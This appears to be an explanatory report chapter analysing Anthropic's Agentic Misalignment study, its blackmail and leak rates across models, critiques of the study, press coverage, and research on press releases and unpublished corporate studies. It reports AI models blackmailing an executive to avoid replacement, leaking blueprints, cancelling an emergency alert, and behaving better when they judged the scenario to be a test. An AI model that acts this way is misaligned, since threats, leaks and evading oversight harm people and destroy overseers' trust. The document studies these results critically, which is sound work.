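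### How Anthropic built the scenario

In June 2025 Anthropic published a fuller study, *Agentic Misalignment*, which tested 16 models from several developers. The title is the company's term for a model independently choosing harmful actions, as a disloyal employee might, to protect its position or pursue a goal.

In the main experiments each model played "Alex", an AI agent that oversees email at a fictional company called Summit Bridge. It could read all the company's messages and send its own without human approval. Anthropic then applied two kinds of pressure:

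- **Replacement.** Emails revealed that the company would wipe Alex that same day and install a new system.
- **Conflicting goals.** The system prompt made serving American interests Alex's primary goal, while the emails showed the company's new leadership adopting a global outlook.

The emails also revealed that Kyle Johnson, the executive in charge of the replacement, was having an affair. Other details in the scenario ruled out Alex's other options. Employees had already tried and failed to change Kyle's mind, and the chief executive and the board could not be reached for the next few hours. Even getting Kyle fired would not help, because his likely successors agreed with him.

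Anthropic did this to make the models easier to compare. Comparison is hard if one model complains to the board, another stalls and a third makes threats, so the researchers tried to funnel all misbehaviour into one category they could count. They ran each model 100 times and classified the transcripts using another Claude model and some automatic text matching.

The researchers also revised the prompts repeatedly to make two models, Claude Sonnet 3.6 and Claude Opus 4, more likely to misbehave. This is normal in *red-teaming*, the practice of deliberately searching for ways to make a system fail. But a high rate of misbehaviour after such a search partly reflects how well the researchers searched.

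### What the rates depend on

With both pressures present, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs. The other columns below show the results when Anthropic removed one of the pressures. The last column comes from a separate scenario at a military contractor, where someone claiming to be from a rival company emails the model to ask for secret blueprints.

| Model | Blackmail: replacement and conflicting goals | Blackmail: replacement only | Leaking blueprints: conflicting goals only |
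|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% | 99% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% | 6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9% | 0% | 76% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% | 44% |

When Anthropic removed both pressures but left the affair in the emails, none of the models blackmailed anyone. The only misbehaviour in these control runs was a single leak by Llama 4 Maverick. So the pressures seem to cause the blackmail, and discovering a secret doesn't seem to be enough on its own.

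The popular story of an AI fighting for its life fits Opus 4's results in the table fairly well, since the model usually made the threat even when it had no assigned goal and its successor shared its priorities. The story does not fit GPT-4.1, whose blackmail rate fell from 80% to about zero when Anthropic removed the conflicting goal. For that model, the instruction to serve American interests seems to have mattered far more than the threat of replacement.

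Most of the other models had high blackmail rates even though the researchers had tuned the prompts only on the two Claude models. This is the study's best evidence that the behaviour was not a quirk that Anthropic had found by searching for it in its own products.

Other results suggest that modest changes to the setup can greatly change the blackmail rate. When the researchers added a direct instruction not to use personal affairs as leverage, Opus 4's rate fell from 96% to 37%. In a separate test, they asked Opus 4 to consider before acting whether it was in an evaluation or in real use. Out of 500 runs, it stated that the situation was real in 21.4% and blackmailed in 55.1% of those. It stated that it was in an evaluation in 64.8% of runs and blackmailed in 6.5% of those. It did not commit to either answer in the remaining runs, so these figures imply only a range for the overall rate,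 between 16% and 30%. That is far below the rates without the question.

Anthropic thought its experiments might therefore underestimate how often models would misbehave in realistic settings. That is possible, but a model playing along with a dramatic story might both call the story real and act out its plot, without any belief that it was real causing the blackmail. Anthropic cautioned that a model's written reasoning may not reflect the process that produces its actions.

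### Why 96% is not a rate in use

These percentages measure how often a model resorts to blackmail when it is in the scenario. To estimate how often blackmail would happen in practice, one has to multiply them by the chance that the scenario arises.

Take an invented example. Companies run 10 million sessions with email agents in a year, and one session in a million contains everything in Anthropic's setup: an imminent replacement, a compromising secret about the person responsible, no other way to object, and nobody checking outgoing mail. The chance that a given session ends in blackmail is

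0.000001 × 0.96 = 0.00000096,

or about one in a million. Over the year there would be ten such situations and nine or ten blackmail attempts. A 96% rate in the test and a rate of about 0.0001% in use would both be correct.

Nobody knows how likely the scenario is to arise, and the answer depends almost entirely on that likelihood. If it were one in ten thousand, the same calculation would give 9,600 attempts for every 100 million sessions, or 960 a year in this example. The likelihood would grow as companies gave agents more access and less supervision. An outsider could also create the situation with forged emails. In the blueprint test, models leaked secrets even though nothing showed that the request came from the rival company.

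The calculation also leaves out any blackmail outside the scenario. There was none in the control runs, but zero in 100 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, so a test of this size provides little evidence about very rare behaviour. The better evidence is that Anthropic knew of no such case in real use, with its own models or other companies'.

### What the company and the headlines kept

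The highlights at the top of Anthropic's June post include two of the main caveats. Models misbehaved when that was the only way to avoid replacement or achieve their goals, and Anthropic had seen no evidence of such behaviour in real deployments. Anthropic mentions only much later that the researchers had revised the prompts to make misbehaviour more likely. Near the end, it also acknowledges a possible "Chekhov's gun" effect. The model may have been inclined to use the affair because the scenario placed it right beside the threat of replacement, much as an audience expects a gun on stage to go off.

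Some of the post's wording is stronger than the experiment supports. Anthropic wrote that the model's calculation in an early demonstration "emerged entirely from its own reasoning about its goals". Nobody told the model to blackmail Kyle, but the researchers had chosen its goal, supplied the secret and removed the alternatives, so "entirely" is wrong.

The first chart in the post shows five popular models from five different developers, all with blackmail rates of 79% or more. The full chart, much further down, includes GPT-4o at 15%, Qwen3-235B at 9% and Llama 4 Maverick at zero. Anthropic did direct readers to it, but those who stopped at the first chart would think the behaviour more uniform than it was. The June study also helped Anthropic by turning a story about Claude into one about the whole industry, as in the headline *Anthropic says most AI models, not just Claude, will resort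 to blackmail*. However, the article also included results that didn't fit its headline, with OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini having rates of only 9% and 1% in an adapted scenario.

The headline of Nolan's (2025) *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* was accurate but incomplete. It mentioned the threat to the models' goals or existence, and "up to" indicated that some rates were lower, but it omitted the forced choice. *Anthropic made LLMs choose between failing and misbehaving* included the forced choice in its headline, which shows that there was room for it. But its text overstated the result by reporting that all the models committed blackmail. Llama 4 Maverick did so only after Anthropic added to the prompt, and then in 12% of runs.

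The most misleading headline was about the study's most artificial scenario, in which Kyle was trapped in a server room without enough oxygen and the model could cancel the alert that would bring help. Anthropic called this setup "extremely contrived" and excluded models that cancelled the alert in more than 1% of control runs, since they might have misunderstood the situation. Of the ten remaining models, seven cancelled it more than half the time when they faced both replacement and conflicting goals. The headline of Live Science's *Threaten an AI chatbot and it will lie* warned that a chatbot will "let you die", as if the result applied to anyone who is hostile to ChatGPT. The article also reported that either replacement or conflicting goals was enough, although Anthropic's published figures came from runs with both.

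Live Science quoted a passage of reasoning in which GPT-4.5 justified letting Kyle die. Anthropic had used the same passage in its post. GPT-4.5 cancelled the alert in only 7% of runs, and when the programmer Simon Willison quoted the passage, he described it as one of the "rare instances".

Researchers have studied more systematically how press releases affect news coverage, but in this case the blame seems fairly clearly split between Anthropic and the press. Anthropic disclosed the forced choice in both the system card and the June highlights, so the headline writers who left it out were responsible for that omission. Anthropic was responsible for the dramatic wording, the selective first chart and the late mention of prompt revision.

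### Lessons from ape language research

*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) made a broader case against this kind of research. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, who wrote it, work at the UK AI Security Institute, which later tested Mythos Preview, and they take the danger from AI seriously. The paper is about *scheming*, in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers do not want.

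Summerfield and colleagues compare research on scheming with efforts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" when she saw a swan, and researchers treated such moments as evidence of real language. The psychologist Herb Terrace then recorded all the interactions between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers. He found that the trainers had unconsciously prompted the signs they hoped to see. Funding for the field collapsed after he published. Summerfield and colleagues think AI researchers risk similar mistakes: relying on anecdotes, omitting controls, working without a clear theory, and describing machines in mental terms.

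The complaint about anecdotes applies more to how Anthropic presented the blackmail study than to the data. Anthropic counted outcomes over hundreds of runs and released its code, but it illustrated the results with the most striking transcripts, including the one from GPT-4.5.

Anthropic's controls were better than the general criticism suggests, since it tested models under each pressure alone and under neither. But its main results lack two useful comparisons. One is the blackmail rate when an ethical option remains open. Anthropic reported that Opus 4 preferred such options but gave no percentage. Companies would have learned more about ordinary risk from that figure than from the 96%. The other is a harmless version of the same conflict. Summerfield and colleagues imagine telling a model to recommend one dessert while informing it that another is better. Nobody would call it a threat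 to humanity if the model wavered between the two, yet the underlying conflict might be the same.

They criticise the theory because nobody had specified what would distinguish scheming from following instructions. If a researcher gives a model a goal and a story in which blackmail achieves it, the model may just be doing what the prompt implies. They also object to language such as Anthropic's claim that models were willing to "intentionally" take harmful actions. They think a model's behaviour in one fictional role tells us little about how it behaves elsewhere, just as playing a gangster doesn't make an actor one. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reprints another example of such language, Anthropic's phrase "deliberate strategic reasoning", in an appendix.

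Summerfield and colleagues are a little unfair to Anthropic when they write that its researchers "admit" in supplementary material that the scenario ruled out other options. The main post has a subsection on this, with examples.

*Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations*, published the same day as the June study, argues roughly that a contrived test is useful because it can show what a model is able to do before it matters. It suggests that researchers also measure how much effort it takes to produce the behaviour. That measurement would have been valuable here, because a model that makes threats after one attempt at writing the prompt is more worrying than one that needs hundreds. Anthropic doesn't say in its post how many revisions it made.

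Summerfield and colleagues accept that capability matters, but reply that a fully compliant model is less dangerous because "you can tell them what to do". The instruction experiment counts against this reply, because Anthropic told Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage and it still did so in 37% of runs. The prompt also gave the model a primary goal, which may have conflicted with that instruction. But real prompts often contain conflicting instructions, so a company that uses such a model has reason to worry either way.

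The defence therefore supports the claim that models can behave like this under pressure, but not the claim in several headlines that they "will".

### David Sacks's attack

In August 2025, Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* reported no significant difference between Opus 4 and its successor, Opus 4.1, on the blackmail test.

In 2026 the study became a political subject. Betsy Atkins, who chairs Google Cloud's advisory board, told Fox Business that every model had "burrowed into systems they were not authorized to get access to". This describes the blackmail scenario poorly, because Anthropic had given the models full access to the fictional company's email. David Sacks, co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, then attacked the study. According to Fox Business' *Expert rips ‘irresponsible’ AI study over blackmail scenarios*, he said that the researchers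 had revised the prompt over 200 times to get a "headline-grabbing result", that blackmail was "really the only logical result" of the setup, and that the AI was following a form of instruction rather than scheming.

Sacks was right that the researchers had worked hard to produce the behaviour. One of them had publicly mentioned using hundreds of prompts. If Anthropic had included this effort in its highlights, Sacks could not have presented it almost as an exposé.

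His claim about logic is wrong, because the models could always accept replacement. Given the same prompt, GPT-4o refrained from blackmail in 85% of runs, and Llama 4 Maverick never blackmailed. His claim about instructions is partly right for GPT-4.1, which stopped blackmailing when Anthropic removed its assigned goal, but not for Opus 4, which still blackmailed in 86% of runs without one.

Sacks also pointed out that a year later nobody had seen this behaviour "in the wild". Anthropic had said the same in the original post, and the invented calculation above shows why one might expect no real cases even if every test result were sound. The lack of cases is a good reason not to fear blackmail from today's chatbots. But it does little to show that the research was irresponsible, since the stated purpose was to find the problem before it appeared in use.

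### The explanation from science fiction

In May 2026 Anthropic published what it believed to be the cause. A model first learns to predict huge amounts of text, mostly from the internet, in a stage called *pretraining*. Further training then teaches it to be a helpful and harmless assistant. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded that the problem was mainly a gap in this later training, rather than accidental rewards for bad behaviour. Nearly all of the safety training for Claude 4 consisted of ordinary chats, in which the model had no tools such as email. In an unfamiliar situation with tools, it reverted to what it had learned in pretraining. It treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and continued it the way such stories usually go, with an AI turning on people.

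The evidence for this is decent but indirect. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as if it had slipped out of the character it learned in safety training. Training a model on documents about Claude's principles and fictional stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. But good stories could help even if bad ones didn't cause the problem. Testing the cause directly would require pretraining a model without the dark science fiction, which would be very expensive.

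Kutasov and colleagues also found that training works better when it includes reasons. Training a model on examples of an AI declining to misbehave in scenarios much like the test reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included the ethical reasoning, it fell to 3%. They got the same improvement from a much smaller set of conversations in which the AI advises a person facing an ethical dilemma.

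The public version of Anthropic's post *Teaching Claude why* announced that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 had achieved a perfect score on the test, never engaging in blackmail. The technical version adds that Anthropic had trained Haiku 4.5 on scenarios similar to the test. Kutasov and colleagues warn that this kind of training can stop the tested behaviour without fixing the underlying problem. They cite Sonnet 4.5, which had the same kind of training and a blackmail rate near zero but misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. The perfect scores of Opus 4.5 and later models are more convincing because Anthropic did not train them on such scenarios. Both versions acknowledge that good scores can't rule out harmful behaviour in untested situations.

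Press coverage again simplified the finding. The headline of Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) leaves out the gap in Anthropic's own safety training, the half of the explanation for which the company was responsible. Anthropic partly invited this with a statement that traced the behaviour to "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". heise online's *Anthropic finds answer* described the original study more carefully and repeated that the scenarios were highly constructed.

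The Next Web (2026) took the explanation to mean that nothing mysterious had happened, because the model had learned a pattern from stories and the test had triggered it. This reading supports Summerfield and colleagues' comparison with an actor, and it makes talk of a "desire" to survive look premature. Unlike an actor, though, a model with access to a real email account would send a real threat, whatever story it was continuing.

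If models learn how to behave from what people write about AI, publicity about the experiment could affect their behaviour. There is a precedent in the Opus 4 system card, where Anthropic reported that an early version of the model sometimes adopted the persona of a deceptive AI, probably because its training data included transcripts from the company's earlier research on deception. Anthropic largely corrected this before release. The blackmail story has since appeared in far more places than those transcripts did, and developers who collect text from the internet will have to decide whether to filter it out.

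## What risk messages and press releases do to readers

People who complain about alarming AI headlines, such as those about Claude and blackmail, assume that headlines change what readers believe. Social scientists have tested parts of this assumption. Two political scientists studied whether news about AI destroying humanity makes people care less about its present harms, and psychologists at Cardiff University traced how exaggeration gets from press releases into the news. None of these researchers used AI developers' own announcements, so any conclusion about company publicity is an inference from their work.

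### Does extinction crowd out other worries?

Many critics think that warnings of existential risk, the danger that AI escapes human control and destroys humanity, distract people from harms that AI already causes. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, makes this charge against AI companies in The Tribune's *Anthropic, OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety*.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the idea in three online experiments during 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. In each experiment, one group read five headlines and their opening lines about AI as a catastrophic risk. Other groups read only about immediate harms or only about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT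 rewrite real news items in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the results.

Participants then rated AI's capability to cause various outcomes, the likelihood of those outcomes within ten years, and how significant their impact would be. The catastrophe headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points in the first study and 0.25 in the third, on a scale from 1 to 5. A rise of 0.25 is equivalent to one reader in four giving a rating one point higher and the rest not changing theirs.

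Under the distraction hypothesis, the same headlines would lower people's ratings of immediate harms. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With so many tests, a few will look significant by chance, so they also calculated adjusted P values, which make it harder for a result to count as significant. By convention, a P value below 0.05 is significant.

| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Change after catastrophe headlines | Adjusted P |
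|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The only clearly significant change was an increase, the opposite of what distraction would cause. But the drop of 0.42 in the second study narrowly missed significance. The third study had more participants and found no such drop. Judging by its published figures, the true effect there probably lay between a fall of about 0.2 and a rise of about 0.4. Averaging the second and third studies gives a fall of about 0.15 on a ten-point scale, which would be small even if it were real.

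Reading about extinction does not seem to make people dismiss other harms, at least right away. Participants in 2024 had probably heard both kinds of warning many times already, and testing the effect of five more headlines can't show the effect of years of coverage. The researchers also removed any difference between sources, so their results don't show whether a warning from OpenAI affects people differently from one by a university professor.

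Another difficulty is that participants don't have to choose between risks when they rate them. They can give a 9 to both extinction and biased hiring software, but a legislative committee with time for one hearing has to choose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, similarly concludes that the experiments are evidence against a simple form of distraction in individuals but don't settle what happens to funding, expertise and the attention of regulators. Shoker's complaint is mostly about those things, so Hoes and Gilardi haven't refuted it.

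Extinction warnings may also do little to move people to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that such warnings have not produced sustained public mobilisation, partly because people avoid thinking about death and can't connect the threat to their own lives. They tested messages on 1,063 people and recommend talking about jobs, relationships and mental health instead. They work for campaigning and policy organisations that want the public to act, so they have a reason to find out which messages work. If they are right, a company that wanted to build public pressure for regulation would do better to warn about unemployment than about extinction.

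### From press release to newspaper

The University of Zurich's press release on Hoes and Gilardi's study made the results look more clear-cut than they were. *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* reported that people worry much more about present risks than about apocalyptic future ones. It left out the near-significant drop in the second study and the fact that participants had rated the impact of the two kinds of risk about equally.

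Such simplification is common. In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) compared 462 press releases on health research, issued by 20 leading British universities in 2011, with the original journal articles and the 668 resulting news stories. They looked for advice to readers that went beyond the article, claims of cause based only on a correlation, and conclusions about humans drawn from studies of animals or cells. For example, if a paper reported that people who drink wine get cancer more often, a release stating that wine raises the risk of cancer counted as exaggerated.

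| | Advice | Causal claims | Conclusions about humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press releases that exaggerated | 40% | 33% | 36% |
| News that exaggerated, when the release did | 58% | 81% | 86% |
| News that exaggerated, when the release did not | 17% | 18% | 10% |
| Exaggerated releases that got any coverage | 59% | 57% | 50% |
| Other releases that got any coverage | 52% | 50% | 43% |

Sumner and colleagues express the association as odds ratios. When a press release exaggerated a causal claim, 81% of stories did too, which is odds of about 4.3 to 1. When the release did not, the odds were about 0.2 to 1, giving an odds ratio of about 20. The ratio was 6.5 for advice and 56 for conclusions about humans, although the last estimate is very imprecise (15 to 211).

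These results make it hard to put all the blame on reporters. Sumner and colleagues don't want to shift it to press officers either, because scientists usually help to draft the releases and approve them.

The researchers had expected exaggeration to attract more news coverage and were surprised to find no statistically significant differences. Exaggerated releases still got coverage about seven percentage points more often in all three analyses, so a small advantage remains possible.

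None of this proves that exaggerated releases cause exaggerated news. If a paper about mice includes a hopeful line about a future cure, the press officer and the reporter might each repeat it independently, and the story would match the release even if the reporter had never read it. Sumner and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. Ruling it out requires changing the releases and seeing whether the news changes too.

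### The trial with 312 press releases

*Claims of causality in health news* (Adams, Challenger and colleagues, 2019) describes a trial with nine British press offices. The offices sent in draft releases, which the researchers randomly assigned to different groups. For some releases, they suggested wording that matched the strength of the evidence, such as "may raise the risk" for a correlation. For others, they suggested an explicit statement about whether the study could establish a cause. Some releases got both suggestions, and the controls got an irrelevant edit, such as "drink" for "beverage". Random assignment should have spread exciting papers about evenly across the groups, so any difference in the resulting news was probably due to the suggestions.

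The news differed only slightly. Headlines matched the evidence in 56% of stories when the researchers had tried to align the press release's wording with it, and in 52% otherwise. The differences in the stories' main claims (62% and 60%) and in caveats about causation (15% and 10%) were small enough to be due to chance.

One reason the effect was small is that the groups ended up with similar releases. Many drafts were already cautious, and press offices could reject any suggestion. The researchers proposed a new headline for only 22 of the 144 releases in the groups meant to receive better wording, and the offices accepted 9. The effect is also somewhat fragile, because it came from releases that got both kinds of suggestion. When the researchers suggested only better wording, 49% of news headlines matched the evidence, slightly fewer than in the control group.

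Adams and colleagues therefore also compared releases by their final content, regardless of their assigned group. The differences were much larger. News headlines matched the evidence 60% of the time when the release's headline did, and 32% when it didn't. Caveats about causation appeared in 20% of stories when the release contained one, and in under 1% when it didn't. But this comparison discards the randomisation, so the result is again only a correlation. Careful press officers may work with careful scientists, whose findings reporters would have described cautiously anyway.

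The trial is therefore weaker evidence of causation than it was designed to provide. Still, reporters read press releases, and a caveat that almost never appears in the news unless the release includes it probably came from the release. Wording seems likely to carry over from releases to news, though nobody can say with much confidence how often.

There is somewhat better evidence that caution does little to reduce coverage. In the randomised comparison, 55% of releases got coverage both when the researchers had tried to align the wording and when they had not. Press offices can evidently change their habits, too. Explicit caveats appeared in under 10% of releases about observational studies in 2014 and 2015, but in over 30% of the drafts that offices sent in for the trial. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020), in *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of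 health news*, also reported a decline in overstatement after researchers began to study it.

### What carries over to a company blog post

Like a university press release, a company's blog post gives busy reporters a short version of a long technical document. One could repeat Sumner and colleagues' method by comparing system cards with the posts that announce them and the news stories that follow. This comparison would have shown that Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview dropped the technical post's uncertainty about how severe the vulnerabilities were. It would not reveal errors in the system card itself or tests that the company never published. Peer reviewers have at least looked at a journal article, whereas a developer often writes both the technical document and the announcement without outside review.

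In the Cardiff trial, about four in five stories omitted the caveat about causation even when the press release contained it. If AI reporters behave similarly, Anthropic should have expected many of them to leave the forced choice out of their blackmail coverage, however clearly it appeared in the highlights. Cautious wording in a release's main claim carried over much more often than a separate caveat did, so a developer that wants reporters to keep a condition should put it in the headline, for example "AI models blackmail when researchers leave them no other way to avoid replacement". Adams and colleagues expect their findings to apply to other kinds of caution, but they only tested statements about cause.

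Frontier developers also have less excuse than universities for dramatic wording. A university press officer may reasonably fear that a dull release will get no coverage, as happened to nearly half the releases in the trial. A major announcement from OpenAI or Anthropic is unlikely to be ignored. Exaggeration could still help developers impress investors, customers or possible recruits, but the health researchers didn't measure those effects.

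The health studies are least useful for judging reassuring claims. Sumner and colleagues counted only claims that went further than the evidence, because universities want their discoveries to look important. An AI developer may want a finding about its own product to look unimportant, and a company that habitually plays down its test results would score well in a study that counted only overstatement.

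### Whether people believe the warnings

In a poll across six countries, most people who picked a side thought AI researchers' warnings were sincere. The poll, described in *Cursa pentru inteligența artificială începe să sperie* (Dima, 2026), was conducted for Politico in the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Spain and Germany. It asked whether employees of AI labs really believe that AI "will kill us all" or are using the warning to market their products. Sincerity was the more common answer in every country, although Americans who had voted for Donald Trump were more likely than Kamala Harris's voters to choose marketing.

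The polling company, Public First, interviewed over 2,000 people in each country between 13 and 15 September 2026, according to Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026). Depending on the country, between 55% and 65% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. The question about sincerity has two weaknesses. It made people choose between belief and marketing, but a company can publicise its employees' honest fears because they attract attention. It also asked about employees, whom people may trust more than executives.

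Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and only 3% had a lot. Yet 73% were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Since 74% and 73% add up to 147%, at least 47% gave both answers.

People can consistently distrust AI companies and fear AI. They may discount what executives say but worry because of researchers who resign, or because of news about AI agents breaking into other companies' computers. They may also distrust the executives because of the warnings, since they think a decent person would stop building something so dangerous. Quinnipiac's figures don't show which explanation is right, but they do show that distrust of the companies doesn't stop people from fearing AI. The public therefore won't necessarily treat a developer's warnings as hype because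 the developer has a poor reputation.

It is harder to tell whether the warnings caused the fear. Executives at several companies called for a slower pace in September 2026, and 69% of Americans in a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults had followed that news, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. The share who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36% in August to 39%, which could be sampling error. Quinnipiac found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed since March. General opinion about AI was therefore fairly stable through a month of unusually prominent warnings, though fear of extinction might have changed more.

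Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, gave a different explanation for the Politico results. He thinks people have heard frightening stories about AI's future without feeling its benefits, and he pointed out that in every country except Spain, at least a third of respondents rarely or never used AI. If he is right, regular users should be less afraid than other people with similar backgrounds and politics. Pollsters could easily check this, but a difference could also mean that fear keeps people from using AI.

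Americans are much less divided about who should check the companies' work. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported requiring developers to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed them down. A year earlier, 72% told Gallup that independent experts should test AI products for safety, according to the advocacy group Public Citizen.

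## Research that companies do not publish

Independent experts with access to an AI product can test it, but testing will not reveal a study that the company finished and did not publish. Outsiders usually learn about such studies only when an employee discloses them or a lawsuit forces the company to hand over documents. The evidence is therefore patchy, though it is much better for social media, where companies have faced years of litigation, than for AI.

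### OpenAI's economic research team

In December 2025, Wired reported that OpenAI had become more "guarded" about publishing research on economic harms AI might cause, such as job losses. According to Landymore's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth*, four sources told Wired that at least two members of the economic research team had quit in frustration over this.

One of the two was the economist Tom Cunningham, who left in September. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025), his farewell message to colleagues described a tension between doing serious research and serving as a "de facto advocacy arm" for the company. Landymore changed this to "propaganda arm", and his headline has Cunningham accusing OpenAI of hiding the truth, but the words eWeek quotes don't go that far.

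Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, responded to the concerns in an internal memo. "My POV on hard subjects is not that we shouldn't talk about them," he wrote. He argued that OpenAI is more than a research institution because it also releases the technology its researchers study. He said people therefore expect it to take responsibility for the outcomes, and it should "build solutions" as well as publish. A spokesperson, Rob Friedlander, told Wired that OpenAI had expanded its economic research since hiring its first chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, in 2024. Friedlander said the team's analysis helps people understand the benefits of AI and the disruption it may cause.

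Kwon's position is reasonable, since a company that discovers its product is putting people out of work should do more than write a paper about it. But if every finding has to wait for a solution, the worst findings may never be published, because OpenAI can't solve unemployment. The published parts of Kwon's memo do not include that condition. However, in *On closed-door AI safety research*, a forum post based partly on conversations with current and former staff at several developers, a former OpenAI policy researcher said it was much harder to publish policy work that presented a problem without a solution.

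Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's policy research, left in October 2024. He explained that so many people now reviewed the company's publications, from so many angles, that he found it hard to publish on everything he considered important. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI was disbanding his team and moving its economists under Chatterji, and that Sam Altman had once berated a board member, Helen Toner, for co-authoring a safety paper that implicitly criticised the company.

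Chatterji reports to Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer and a veteran of political damage control, according to the Wired report summarised in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*. This creates a conflict of interest even if Lehane never blocks a paper, because economists can guess which results would please the person in charge of the company's image.

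Outsiders can't verify the central accusation. None of these accounts identifies a study that OpenAI suppressed or gives the number of studies the team began. Most of Wired's sources are anonymous, and people who leave a company may have several reasons for going. OpenAI did publish some of Cunningham's work. He co-authored research on how people use ChatGPT, according to *Tom Cunningham*, his staff page at METR, the outside evaluator where he now works. Friedlander's reply doesn't settle the matter either, because a team can publish more papers every year and still hold back the embarrassing ones.

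OpenAI has since published work on job losses, so it is not refusing to discuss the subject. Its *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) analyses 921 occupations covering 148 million American jobs and identifies those at risk of automation. The tone is reassuring, though. OpenAI stresses that AI may be able to do many of an occupation's tasks without eliminating the occupation, and it filed the post under "Global Affairs" on its website.

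The reassurance may be justified. At a European Central Bank forum in 2026, Chatterji said that the feared mass job losses had not happened. Researchers at the bank, which does not sell AI products, had also reported seeing no sign of mass layoffs caused by AI, according to 杨 in *AI会带来失业？*. But only OpenAI knows whether its data contain early signs of trouble that others can't yet see.

More economists may soon study those data. OpenAI (2026) invited outside researchers to apply for a $25,000 grant, $7,500 a month for an assistant, and access to usage data under a non-disclosure agreement. Its suggested questions include which occupations are losing work to AI and who is not benefiting. Researchers keep their independence in design and analysis, but they must coordinate publication with OpenAI "to ensure accuracy, privacy protection, legal compliance, and appropriate context". Ensuring "appropriate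 context" could mean anything from requesting an extra footnote to pressing researchers to soften a conclusion. OpenAI didn't specify whether it could block a paper, though it described all the terms as preliminary.

### How ten sound studies can mislead

Selective publication can mislead people even when every published paper is correct. Suppose a company's economists run ten equally good studies of how its AI affects the hiring of junior staff. Five find that hiring rose by 4%, and five find that it fell by 4%. The average of all ten is zero:

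(5 × 4 − 5 × 4) / 10 = 0

The company publishes the five favourable studies and one of the unfavourable ones, and withholds the other four. The average of the published studies is

(5 × 4 − 1 × 4) / 6 ≈ 2.7

A reader of these six papers would conclude that AI raises junior hiring by nearly 3%, and that harm is the exception. A referee who checked each paper would find nothing wrong, and the one unfavourable paper would make the company look candid. If the company ran a hundred studies and chose which to publish in the same way, it would publish sixty, the average would still be 2.7%, and readers would be more confident in it.

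A reader could correct for this if they knew what share of its unfavourable studies the company published. If it published one in five, then one published unfavourable study would imply about five in total. The table assumes that the company publishes every favourable study.

| Share of unfavourable studies the company publishes | Unfavourable studies implied by the one in print | Unfavourable share of all studies |
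|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1 in 6 (17%) |
| 50% | 2 | 2 in 7 (29%) |
| 20% | 5 | 5 in 10 (50%) |

The same six papers are consistent with every row. Readers do not know how many studies the company started, which is why some researchers want companies to register studies in advance.

The amount of unpublished work does not by itself indicate distortion. If the company had chosen the four studies to withhold at random, the remaining six would on average give an accurate result. The bias can also be in the opposite direction. eWeek contrasts OpenAI with Anthropic, whose chief executive has repeatedly warned that AI could automate much white-collar work. A company with that public position might be tempted to publish the five alarming studies and only one of the others, which would lead readers to think that AI cuts junior hiring by 2.7%.

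### Publication review at Google DeepMind

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. According to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), the newspaper cited seven current and former scientists who described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy. DeepMind now held back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, and researchers often had to convince several colleagues that a paper deserved publication. An excerpt in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) also quotes a current researcher who could not imagine the company releasing the transformer papers today. The transformer is the design behind modern language models, and publishing it greatly helped Google's competitors.

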